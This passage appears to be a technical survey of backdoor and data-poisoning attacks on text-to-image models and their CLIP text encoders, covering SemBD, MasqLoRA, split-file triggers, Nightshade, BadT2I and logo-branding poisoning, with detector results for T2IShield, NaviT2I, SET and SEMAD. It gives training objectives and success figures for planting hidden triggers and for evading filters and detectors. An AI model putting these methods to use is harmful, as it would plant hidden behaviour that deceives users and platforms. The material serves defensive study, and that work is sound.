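Chen, Jeong and colleagues found that EvilEdit's success rate fell from 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 46% on SDXL. A backdoor method designed for one model may therefore need considerable changes to work on another. Li and colleagues measured a 13% success rate on SDXL, about as low as their average on the older model.

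### When the trigger is a meaning

Most of these triggers are particular words or characters, which a defender could in principle find by testing a long list. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a situation, such as a certain animal doing a certain thing in a certain place, and any wording that describes it can activate the backdoor.

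This is possible because CLIP gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The method, called SemBD, takes several paraphrases of the situation and trains the key and value matrices to treat them all like the hidden description. In simplified form, training minimises

L = Σ ‖W′ c_full − W c_target‖² + λ Σ ‖W′ c_part − W c_part‖²

Here c_full is the embedding of a complete paraphrase, and c_part is the embedding of a fragment that mentions only some of the elements. The λ term keeps the response to fragments unchanged. Adding it reduced how often incomplete descriptions set off the backdoor from 78% to 3% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 81% to 6% in SDXL.

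Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested the backdoor with 100 new paraphrases written by a language model, and it worked for all of them in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over five pairs of situations and targets, the average success rate was above 99% in both models. They also wrote new prompts that left out one element, and some of these set off the backdoor much more often than the fragments did:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
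|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Prompts that nearly match the trigger can therefore activate the backdoor too, especially in SDXL. This may help defenders, since a tester could find the backdoor without describing the exact situation, but the tester would still have to think of something close to it.

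SemBD also changed ordinary pictures more than some of the other attacks. Its LPIPS score, which measures visible difference from the clean model's pictures, was 0.33, compared with 0.18 for Rickrolling and 0.19 for EvilEdit. Its FID was slightly better than the clean model's, so the pictures didn't look worse. A user without the original model for comparison would probably not notice the change.

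Further training on clean pictures did not remove the backdoor, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Pruning, which sets part of a network's numbers to zero, removed the backdoor only when it also damaged the model. With 30% of the numbers set to zero, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. With 50% set to zero, the backdoor stopped working, but FID doubled from 24 to 48.

### Backdoors in add-on files

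Many users keep a standard model and download small files that add a new character or style to it. These files come in several forms, which give their makers different amounts of control.

The smallest of these files are learned word embeddings, also known as textual inversion. The maker adds a new word to the encoder's vocabulary and adjusts its vector until the word reproduces the subject of some example pictures. The rest of the model is unchanged, so the file can affect only prompts that contain the new word. But the new word can influence the vectors of the words after it, so a trigger could combine the new word with an ordinary one. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) explores using backdoors in these embeddings to censor concepts.

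DreamBooth retrains the model on a few pictures of a subject to link that subject to a chosen word. A 2024 attack by Huang and colleagues uses such personalisation methods to link a trigger to the wrong object. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the attack needed only five pictures and took about two minutes. It succeeded 75% of the time on average on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it damaged ordinary pictures more than the other attacks did, raising FID from 23.8 to 28.5. The victim also has to download a complete altered model, because the attack changes the whole denoising network.

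Low-rank adapters are the most widely shared of these files. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 868,069 new adapters a month on Civitai. Most adapters are 2 to 200 megabytes, and the most popular have been downloaded hundreds of thousands or millions of times. Users choose them by preview pictures, descriptions and ratings, none of which show what else the adapter has learned.

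Hiding a backdoor in an adapter takes more than training it on misleading examples. Lyu and colleagues tried that first, training an adapter to draw a car normally but a different object when an adjective came before the word "car". The adapter produced the hidden object in only 5.4% of pictures. The two phrases have similar embeddings, and an adapter has few parameters with which to produce very different results for similar inputs, so training for one phrase kept undoing the training for the other.

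Lyu and colleagues solved this with MasqLoRA, which moves the phrases apart in the text encoder. It adds a training goal that pulls the trigger's embedding towards the hidden object and away from the normal one. It also gives more weight to the noisy early steps, where the model sets the outline of the picture. The success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, as judged by the multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adapter worked slightly less well in normal use, with a CLIP score of 0.314 compared with 0.324 for a harmless adapter.

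People often combine several adapters and publish the result, which could either dilute a backdoor or spread it. Chen, Li and colleagues trained adapters with backdoors meant to survive this mixing and tested them on Civitai and a similar platform, Liblib. They report success rates close to 100%, even after more than five rounds of typical mixing by users, and neither platform detected the backdoors. They say the platforms check preview pictures and look for copies of existing adapters but have no tools for finding harmful behaviour in an adapter's numbers. The researchers told both platforms what they found.

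### A trigger split between two files

Testing each file separately can miss a backdoor that needs two of them. In *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) trained a text encoder to turn a trigger into an unusual embedding, and a denoising network to turn that embedding into a chosen picture. The attack works only when both files are backdoored, because a clean encoder never produces the embedding and a clean network isn't trained to turn it into the chosen picture.

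When both the encoder and the network were altered, the output was almost identical to the chosen picture, with a structural similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. When only the network was altered, the similarity was 0.11. Unlike an attack on the encoder alone, this attack can make the generator reproduce an exact image. It also worked on several other versions of Stable Diffusion and its encoder when Jiang and colleagues altered both parts.

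An attack that needs both files reaches far fewer victims, since a user has to choose both. An attacker could make this more likely by offering two parts that people would naturally combine, such as an encoder for anime terms and a network for a matching style. *LoRango* (2026) applies the same idea to low-rank adapters, with hidden behaviour that two adapters activate when used together.

### Would a trigger reach anyone's prompt?

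An unusual trigger, such as a foreign letter, does nothing until it appears in a prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the shared prompts and rewriting tools discussed earlier could insert it. But the attacker then has to reach the same person twice, once with the model file and once with the text. Other software might also remove the letter before it reaches the model.

Adapters make this easier. Chen, Li and colleagues describe how each adapter on Civitai comes with one or more words that users should include in the prompt to produce the new character or style. The attacker therefore knows in advance a word that nearly every user will type. MasqLoRA's trigger is a common adjective followed by such a word, a phrase some users will type without being told to.

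Ordinary words can also be triggers on their own, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with "dog". They appear in many prompts, but users notice them sooner. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100, someone who tries 50 different prompts has about a 40% chance of seeing the hidden behaviour. That chance falls to 0.5% if the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000. Yet if 10,000 people use the file for 100 prompts each, even the rare trigger would appear about 100 times.

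The attacker can avoid this trade-off if the hidden content looks normal. Li and colleagues give the example of a request for a cola that always produces the same brand. Few users would suspect a backdoor, because the picture shows what they asked for, and a model might often produce a well-known brand anyway. A user could spot the pattern only by comparing many pictures. Such advertising seems a more realistic use of a common trigger than replacing every dog with a cat.

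In some cases, the attacker types the trigger instead of the victim. Chen, Li and colleagues describe adapters with a secret key that lets the attacker produce harmful pictures. If a company built a public service on such an adapter, the attacker could enter the key and get content the company never meant to offer.

There is much less evidence that real attacks happen than that they are possible. Li and colleagues mention one suspicious model on Hugging Face with more than 33,000 downloads in a month, but it classifies text rather than generating images. The high success rates come from tests in which researchers supplied both the altered file and the trigger, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter the two together.

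## Can a hidden trigger be found before it is used?

A hidden trigger can sometimes be found before it is used, depending on the backdoor. A defender can check each prompt as it arrives or audit the model file before anyone uses it. Trying out possible triggers one by one is rarely practical. At about seven seconds per image, testing each of CLIP's 49,152 tokens would take one graphics card four days, and testing every pair of tokens would take more than 500 years. The three main detectors below check each prompt by looking inside the model for signs that a trigger is active. They need white-box access but no knowledge of the trigger.

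### Attention maps that look alike

The words in a prompt normally have different attention maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger can make all the maps look similar. Their explanation is that the trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own picture. The simpler of their two detectors averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps and measures how much the maps differ:

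F = (1/L) Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

M_i is the map of token *i*, and M̄ is the mean of all *L* maps. The first detector flags a prompt if F is below a cut-off. The second uses a classifier trained on clean and triggered prompts to examine how the maps vary together.

Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. VillanDiffusion hides the backdoor in an adapter for the denoising network. The triggers and hidden pictures were new, but the same attack methods had been used to set up the detectors.

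| Detector | Backdoor | Triggered prompts caught | Share of alarms that were real | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Rickrolling | 97.8% | 92.5% | 8% |
| Simple | VillanDiffusion | 95.8% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Classifier | Rickrolling | 85.8% | 96.6% | 3% |
| Classifier | VillanDiffusion | 95.0% | 80.2% | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts for each attack. If that assumption holds, the simple detector flagged about half of the clean prompts given to the VillanDiffusion models.

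The check itself takes 9 to 36 milliseconds, while generating the picture takes 14 seconds on the same graphics card. But the check needs the attention maps from the whole generation process, so it can only withhold a finished picture.

T2IShield can also look for the trigger in a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, keeps the half that still produces a similar picture, and repeats this until one token is left. The search takes about 39 seconds. Wang and colleagues then edited the text encoder to treat the trigger like an empty prompt, which cut the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 1%.

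This kind of detection depends on the trigger taking over the picture. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that EvilEdit and backdoors in learned word embeddings don't produce the similar attention maps that T2IShield relies on, so T2IShield is ineffective against them.

### Masking one word at a time

NaviT2I, the detector from Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, checks how strongly the denoising network reacts to each word. It replaces the tokens of the prompt with filler, one at a time, skipping common words such as "the". For each replacement *k*, it calculates

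V_k = change in the network's activations / change in the text embedding

Activations are the outputs of the network's layers. Dividing by the change in the embedding adjusts for some words contributing more to the meaning than others. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the average of the V values that remain after leaving out the top quarter. If four words have the made-up values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, the score is 3.0. If the last value is 1.2 instead, the score is 1.2.

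NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step, because the text has the most influence early on. Zhai and colleagues checked this by switching between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation. The picture matched the prompt used in the early steps, even when the other prompt was used for more steps.

The average caption in the test had six words to replace, so NaviT2I's check took about seven passes through the network, instead of the 50 needed to generate a picture. The check took 1.2 seconds per prompt. T2IShield took 7.4 seconds, including the time to generate the picture, and UFID, which generates pictures from several variants of a prompt and compares them, took 33 seconds. NaviT2I can stop a prompt before the model generates a picture, but longer prompts take more time to check.

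Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with triggers in half of the prompts. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average accuracy | Accuracy on EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| T2IShield, classifier | 78.0% | 67.6% | 50.8% |
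| UFID | 69.3% | 59.0% | 47.2% |

NaviT2I also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a diffusion transformer. Its AUROC there was 99.9% for a Rickrolling backdoor that replaced the whole scene and 82.8% for one that changed the style.

A working detector needs a cut-off, although the AUROC doesn't depend on one. NaviT2I flags any prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, this would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts. A higher cut-off would cause fewer false alarms but miss more triggers.

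### Turning the attention up and down

Some triggers don't depend on any particular word. IBA, a 2025 attack, uses the grammatical structure of the sentence, so replacing one word may reveal little. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the cross-attention instead. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

R_λ = softmax(λ · QKᵀ / √d) V

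SET then measures the mean squared difference between R_λ and the normal output. In the earlier attention example, "dog", "on" and "beach" had scores of 3, 1 and 2, and the output was 0.674 for fur and 0.254 for sand. Multiplying the scores by 0.2 brings them closer together and changes the output to 0.429 and 0.356, a mean squared difference of about 0.035. Multiplying them by 7 gives "dog" almost all the weight and raises the difference to about 0.085.

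A backdoor changes how the output responds, but the response can be larger or smaller than normal depending on the attack. SET therefore learns the normal range from 1,000 clean prompts. It repeats the measurement with five factors over the first five denoising steps, and a small network converts the results into a point *z*. SET flags the prompt if this point is too far from the centre *c* of the clean ones:

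‖z − c‖² > R²

The radius R also comes from the clean prompts. If each factor requires a separate run, the check takes about 30 passes through the denoising network, which is more than NaviT2I needs but fewer than generating a full picture takes.

Li, Li and colleagues compared the detectors on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. BadT2I, one of the five, uses poisoned training data. These are the AUROC figures, with average accuracy in the last column:

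| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, classifier | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% | 76.2% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% | 77.6% |
| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% | 84.8% |

T2IShield's 5.5% means that it nearly always rated IBA's triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. SET ranked them much better, but its accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%. Its scores separated most of the triggered prompts from the clean ones, so the radius it learned from clean prompts was evidently a poor cut-off for this backdoor.

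SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, 44.5% with 1,200 and 70.1% with 1,500. Someone checking an unknown model has no triggered prompts to tune the settings with, so the 95.1% may be hard to reproduce. Results for the other detectors also vary between studies. T2IShield's classifier had an AUROC of 99.8% on BadT2I in this study, but Zhai and colleagues measured 62.1% and 70.7% for two versions of that attack, with the same generator and caption collection.

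*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that follows the whole denoising process. It learns from clean prompts how the attention, the noisy array and the estimated noise usually change from one step to the next. It flags a prompt if the actual changes are far from the ones it predicted. The detector doesn't rely on the signature of a known attack, but it could miss a backdoor whose effect is smaller than its normal prediction error.

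Detectors that examine only the denoising process would miss an altered text encoder that gave a triggered prompt exactly the embedding of an ordinary description. The attacks tested so far evidently don't match the embedding that closely, since they leave detectable traces. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that some detectors work less well against triggers defined by meaning, with detection rates as low as 2% to 25.8% for T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I.

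### How many alarms would be real?

Half of the prompts in these tests were triggered, but in real use triggers would be rare. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and that a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A million prompts would give these results:

| Prompts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

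Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, about one in 106. With the 11.5% false-alarm rate estimated for NaviT2I, about one alarm in 1,200 would be real.

A service that blocked every flagged prompt would therefore mostly turn away honest users. It could instead run a second check on the flagged prompts. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 47% of the remaining alarms would be real, and the two checks together would catch 90 of the 100 triggers. But two detectors that examine the same network may well make the same mistakes. The service could also record which words cause alarms, because a real word trigger should recur, while false alarms would probably involve many different words.

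### Auditing a text encoder

An audit examines the model file, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to use the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026) found in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that planting a backdoor in a text encoder can also change how the model responds to prompts that contain no trigger. They used the Rickrolling method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to link a trigger to a black-and-white style. When they then asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat without the trigger, the altered model drew the cat in colour.

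Their explanation starts with the drift of a prompt *x*, the difference between its embeddings in the altered and the clean encoder:

Δf(x) = f_backdoor(x) − f_clean(x)

Chen and Zhu argue that the training, which tries to move triggered prompts without moving clean ones, barely shifts the target's own embedding, x₀, but distorts the space around it. For a prompt a small distance δ away, the drift is approximately

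Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J δ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how quickly the drift changes as one moves away from the target. If J is large, two prompts with almost the same meaning can drift very differently. To estimate the size of J, Chen and Zhu divided the difference in drift between neighbouring prompts by the original distance between them. In a made-up example, two prompts that were 0.20 apart and whose drifts differed by 0.10 would have a ratio of 0.5. The ratios were higher around black-and-white prompts than around unrelated ones, and the differences in drift lay mostly along a few directions.

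This may explain why styles are more fragile than objects. A phrase like "black and white" probably shifts the embeddings of cats, cars and cities in a similar direction, so distorting that direction affects them all.

SEMAD, Chen and Zhu's audit method, measures both the embeddings and the pictures:

drift score = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoor(x))

Δs = s(x, picture from altered model) − s(x, picture from clean model)

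*s* is the CLIP score from a clean copy of CLIP, and both pictures start from the same noise. For each target, the test used 120 related prompts and 120 unrelated ones, none containing a trigger. The average drift score was 9.43 times as high for related prompts as for unrelated ones when the target was black and white, 3.17 times when it was a blurry style, and 1.50 times when it was a dog.

With the black-and-white backdoor, the CLIP scores of related prompts fell by up to 0.10, about a third, while those of unrelated prompts hardly changed, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). With the dog backdoor, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). The worst-affected 5% of dog prompts lost at least 0.026, compared with 0.023 for unrelated prompts, and at the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. These figures give little support to Chen and Zhu's view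 that the worst-affected dog prompts were seriously damaged.

Backdoor papers, including those on MELT and SemBD, usually report that ordinary prompts work almost as well as before. This is compatible with Chen and Zhu's results because those papers average scores over general captions. If one caption in 1,000 is for a black-and-white picture and its score falls by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.0001. These averages are good evidence that most prompts still work, but they can't rule out damage to prompts near the target.

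It is unclear how common such damage is. Backdoors in learned word embeddings, which leave the rest of the encoder unchanged, caused hardly any damage. Chen and Zhu leave the study of backdoors in the denoising network to future work.

SEMAD also needs a clean encoder for comparison. If the supplier claims that the encoder is the unmodified original, comparing the files' fingerprints is simpler and would reveal any change. Drift scores are more useful for an openly modified encoder, such as one retrained for anime. An auditor could calculate them for thousands of prompts without generating pictures, then look for topics with unusually high drift. But harmless training for anime would presumably increase drift on anime prompts too. Chen and Zhu included a harmlessly retrained encoder in their comparison of CLIP scores, but they trained it on general captions and tested it on general prompts,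 so their comparison doesn't show how to tell a specialised encoder from a backdoored one.

Chen and Zhu argue that removing a trigger, as T2IShield does, would leave the drift in place because the edit applies to the trigger and not to the prompts around the hidden target. They did not measure this. They propose training the altered encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. A user who has the clean encoder and doesn't need the supplier's changes can use it instead.

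## Can poisoned training data change what a word produces?

In experiments, poisoned training data can change what a word produces, and this takes fewer poisoned pictures than the size of the training collections suggests. Some experiments trained a model from scratch, while others fine-tuned an already trained one. Fine-tuning collections are much smaller, so a poisoner can supply a much larger share of them.

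### Few pictures per word

The effect of poisoned data on a word depends on how much of the training material about that word is poisoned. A picture of a dog on a beach teaches a model very little about violins, so a thousand bad pairs about violins could matter even in a dataset of two billion pairs.

Suppose a collection has 600 million image-caption pairs and one caption in 100,000 mentions a violin (these numbers are made up). That makes 6,000 violin pictures. If an attacker adds 1,000 more, they are only 0.00017% of the collection but a seventh of the violin pictures. A word that occurs in one caption in 1,000 is much better protected, because 1,000 added pictures would be about 0.17% of its examples.

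Nightshade, a 2024 tool from the University of Chicago, exploits this. Its developers examined LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION often used for training, and found very few pictures for any one concept, even counting those with related words. They then corrupted what a model drew for a word such as "dog" simply by adding 500 to 1,000 wrongly captioned pictures to its training data.

### Nightshade

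A cat with the caption "dog" is easy to filter out, so Nightshade uses pictures that match their captions. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the procedure. The software generates a picture of another concept, say a cat, and then alters a real picture of a dog very slightly so that an image model processes it much like the cat. In simplified form, it minimises

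D(F(x + δ), F(x_cat)), with a limit on the size of δ

Here *x* is the dog picture and δ is the change to its pixels, after which a person still sees a dog. F converts a picture into features, and D measures the distance between two sets of features.

An image of a dog can be altered so that its compressed array resembles a cat's. This attack suits latent diffusion models because their denoising network works on compressed arrays instead of pixels. If the altered images are captioned "dog" in the training data, the network learns to draw cat features for that caption. The frozen text encoder still produces the same vectors for "dog", but the denoising network now responds to them differently.

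Fewer than 100 of Nightshade's optimised pictures were enough to corrupt a word in SDXL during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Nightshade's developers fine-tuned several models, including SDXL, and trained one smaller model from scratch. Both a CLIP classifier and people judged the results. Poisoning a model of SDXL's size from the start would probably take more pictures, because the altered ones would compete with every clean example of the word.

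Poisoning one word also damages related words. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* gives the example of poison aimed at "dog" that degrades "puppy" and "wolf". These words have similar embeddings, and the cross-attention layers apply the same matrices to all of them, so a changed response to one partly carries over to the others.

*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) describes poisoning models to produce unsafe pictures from harmless prompts, such as one for a photo of a cat. The effect spread to prompts the researchers had not targeted, which would be a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. They identified conceptual similarity as an important cause of the spread. Poisoning many concepts at once can stop a model from producing coherent pictures. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) analyses this collapse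 and confirms it in experiments.

This general damage makes Nightshade useful as a defence, which is how its developers present it. Artists treat their pictures before publishing them, so a company that trains on them against the artist's wishes risks harming its model. The aim is to make unlicensed data more expensive to use. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* puts the combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, at more than 8.8 million, but download counts don't show how many treated pictures have ended up in training data. A saboteur could also use the same method against a word unrelated to their own work.

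### A trigger in the captions

Nightshade changes what a word produces for everyone who uses it. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BadT2I, a method that changes the picture only if the prompt also contains a trigger. Zhai and colleagues mostly used a character that is invisible on screen as the trigger.

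To make "dog" produce a cat, they took 250 captioned pictures of cats, replaced "cat" with "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They also used 250 ordinary pairs with dogs. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

L_trigger = average of ‖ε*(z_cat, "dog" caption with trigger) − ε(z_cat, original caption)‖²

L_normal = average of ‖ε*(z_dog, original caption) − ε(z_dog, original caption)‖²

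ε is the original denoising network, ε* is the copy in training, and z_cat and z_dog are noisy arrays made from the pictures. The trigger loss teaches the copy to treat the altered caption as a request for a cat. The normal loss keeps its response to ordinary dog captions unchanged.

This is more than data poisoning, because the attacker also chooses the losses and so has to run the training. Zhai and colleagues assume the attacker is a dishonest training service or someone who publishes a finished model. They also tried poisoned pairs with the ordinary training loss, which is closer to what an outsider could achieve by uploading data. In this test, the backdoor was meant to put a fixed image in the corner of each picture. It worked, but compared with the version that used the extra loss, it reproduced the image less accurately and ordinary pictures came out worse.

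Classifiers trained for the purpose judged how often the full method succeeded:

| What the trigger changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Adds a fixed image in the corner | 88.5–98.8% |
| Replaces one object with another | 65.8–73.0% |
| Adds a style | 60.1–75.7% |

The quality of images from ordinary prompts hardly changed, with an FID of 12.97 before poisoning and between 12.75 and 13.44 afterwards. The model also drew a kitten when the prompt combined the trigger with "puppy", although "puppy" never appeared in the training captions. The effect seems to spread to related words, as it does with Nightshade.

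Further fine-tuning on clean data doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. The corner image still appeared after 10,000 more training steps. Adding the trigger to ordinary captions, in the same position the attacker had used, removed the backdoor quickly, but a defender would first have to know the trigger.

### A logo that no prompt mentions

Poisoned data can also affect pictures without any trigger. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that didn't mention it. The model then drew the toy in every picture, even for "a cozy campfire scene". Since nothing in the captions accounts for the toy, the network apparently learns to add it whatever the text is. Classifier-free guidance probably doesn't remove it, because the toy would be in the predictions both with and without the prompt.

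For the attack itself, they replaced the toy with a company logo. Their software finds a place where the logo looks natural, such as the front of a backpack, and blends it into the picture without changing the caption. When people reviewed 25 altered pictures mixed with 25 originals, they seldom noticed the manipulation.

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL with low-rank adapters on two collections, one of pictures from the generator Midjourney and one of tarot cards. They then counted how many generated pictures contained the logo, averaged over eight invented logos:

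| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney collection | Tarot collection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. With every training picture altered, FLUX drew the logo in 23.9% of pictures after training on the Midjourney collection and in 33.9% after training on the tarot cards.

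These are very high shares of poisoned data. Someone who compiles and uploads a fine-tuning dataset could easily reach them because they control all of it, but a quarter of LAION-2B would be about 500 million pictures. We can therefore learn little from these results about models trained from scratch on the web.

Tying the logo to a word takes much less poisoned data. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, altering 5% of the collection was enough for it to appear in 48.5% of the test pictures. This is probably because, as with Nightshade, a small share of the collection can be a large share of the examples for one word.

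The logo can also pass to other models. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on pictures from a poisoned one, the fine-tuned model drew the logo too. Someone who shares pictures generated by a poisoned model could spread the advertising without knowing it.

### Poisoning CLIP itself

None of these attacks change the text encoder. An attacker could instead poison the captioned pictures CLIP learns from, which would affect every system that later uses it. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of 3 million and 15 million pairs. They chose one picture and added copies of it with captions about something else, such as basketball. With three such pairs among 3 million, 40% of the trained models assigned the picture to the chosen wrong class, out of 1,000 possible classes. With 15 pairs among 15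 million, the rate was 20%.

They also planted a backdoor by putting a small pattern on many different pictures, all with captions about the target. With 300 altered pictures in the smaller collection, the pattern caused the intended error half the time. The cosine similarity between two unrelated pictures was normally about 0.1, but it was 0.78 when both had the pattern.

CLIP can learn a false pair by moving the picture's vector towards the caption's, or the caption's vector towards the picture's. Carlini and Terzis wanted to corrupt the image encoder, so they paired the picture with many different captions, because training can move one picture's vector more easily than the vectors of all the captions. They report that the text encoder can also be attacked, but they give success rates only for the image encoder.

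Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder, so poisoning the image encoder wouldn't directly change the images it generates. A poisoned image encoder could still distort the filtering of training data and the CLIP scores in later experiments. StyleCLIP uses both encoders, and an error in either could send an edit in the wrong direction. StyleCLIP's sentence templates wouldn't correct a false vector for "beard", just as they wouldn't correct a typo.

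A diffusion model may tolerate unusual CLIP vectors better than StyleCLIP does. Its denoising network learns what to draw for CLIP's vectors from its own captioned pictures. If "beard" has an unusual vector that is still distinct from other words' vectors, the network can learn to draw a beard for it. StyleCLIP has no such training stage and uses CLIP's representation of a beard unchanged.

StyleGAN, which draws the faces, learns from pictures without captions. A poisoner could make glasses more common in its output by adding portraits with glasses, but its training data has no words to associate them with. GANs that train on captions, such as StyleGAN-T and GigaGAN, don't have this protection.

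The original CLIP trained on 400 million pairs, far more than these experiments used. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) looked at LAION-400M, a collection of similar size. LAION distributes web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains were for sale, so a buyer could replace the pictures there but not the captions. The researchers worked out which pictures they could control for $1,000, then replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy. In 60% of attempts, the poisoned model misclassified the chosen picture as intended.

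### Cleaning the data

LAION's compilers filtered pictures by CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. This should catch many crude mislabellings, but it may miss Nightshade's altered pictures of dogs, which still look like dogs. Jang and colleagues found that adding a logo to a picture changed its CLIP score by only 0.008 on average. An attacker can also start with pictures that score well, so that they still pass the filter after being altered.

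Deduplication does little to stop poisoning either. Carlini and Terzis point out that slightly changing each copy is enough to evade a search for exact duplicates. The altered pictures in Silent Branding are all different, and only the logo repeats. Jang and colleagues could find the logo by showing GPT-4o several pictures at once and asking about the whole set, but they left a version efficient enough for large collections to future work.

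Many developers now discard the original captions and have a vision-language model write new ones, which removes false captions supplied by an attacker. This might also neutralise some of Nightshade's pictures, since a captioning model that mistook the altered dog for a cat would write a caption that matches the cat-like features. But the captioning model can also be attacked. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that the model described them wrongly. Without access to the models' internals, they succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Some defences helped, but an attacker who knew about them could get around them.

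Detecting treated pictures has worked best against known tools. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) made treated pictures with the public protection tools and used them to train a detector that recognises and removes the changes. It found 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. If it did as well on real data, an artist community would need about 500,000 treated pictures for 100 to slip through. The detector also generalises across several existing tools, although one that alters pictures in a very different way might evade it. For artists, LightShed is an attack on their protection, and the University of Cambridge reports that the team wanted to warn them about the protection's weaknesses.

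False alarms matter less here than in the prompt checks described earlier, because a developer with two billion pictures can throw away 1% of the clean ones and still have 1.98 billion. Missed poison is the bigger problem, as *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) shows for a later stage of training. Some developers refine a generator with preference data, records of which of two pictures people liked better. The researchers poisoned such data and tested six statistical detectors. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each detector found fewer than 7% of the poisoned examples. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best found 23.8%.

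### Cases outside the laboratory

There appears to be no confirmed case in which deliberate poisoning changed a deployed image generator. The 2026 TechRadar article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* names none and explains that commercial models are harder to poison because companies filter their data. Cases could also go unnoticed, since companies seldom publish their training data and a model may produce bad images for a word for many other reasons.

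A public OpenCLIP model learned a backdoor that nobody had planted on purpose. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found the backdoor in the 3-million-pair collection that Carlini and Terzis had used, by searching for training pictures whose embeddings have unusually few close neighbours, a sign of poisoning in its tests.

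## Can the picture given with a prompt override the text or block the edit?

In experiments, an input picture can both override the text and block the edit. Words written in the picture can change the output even if the prompt doesn't mention them, and faint changes to the pixels can spoil an edit. The pixel changes are less dependable, because compression or a change of model can weaken their effect. In one study, edits of the altered pictures often followed the prompt slightly better than edits of untouched ones.

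### How a picture enters the editor

Image-to-image editing, the simplest method, compresses the photograph with the autoencoder, adds random noise and then removes the noise under the guidance of the prompt. With more noise, less of the photograph survives and the text has more influence. Inversion computes suitable noise from the photograph instead of using random noise, and instruction-trained editors such as InstructPix2Pix receive the compressed photograph as an extra input. All three methods start by passing the photograph through the autoencoder's encoder, so a disturbance there can affect every later step.

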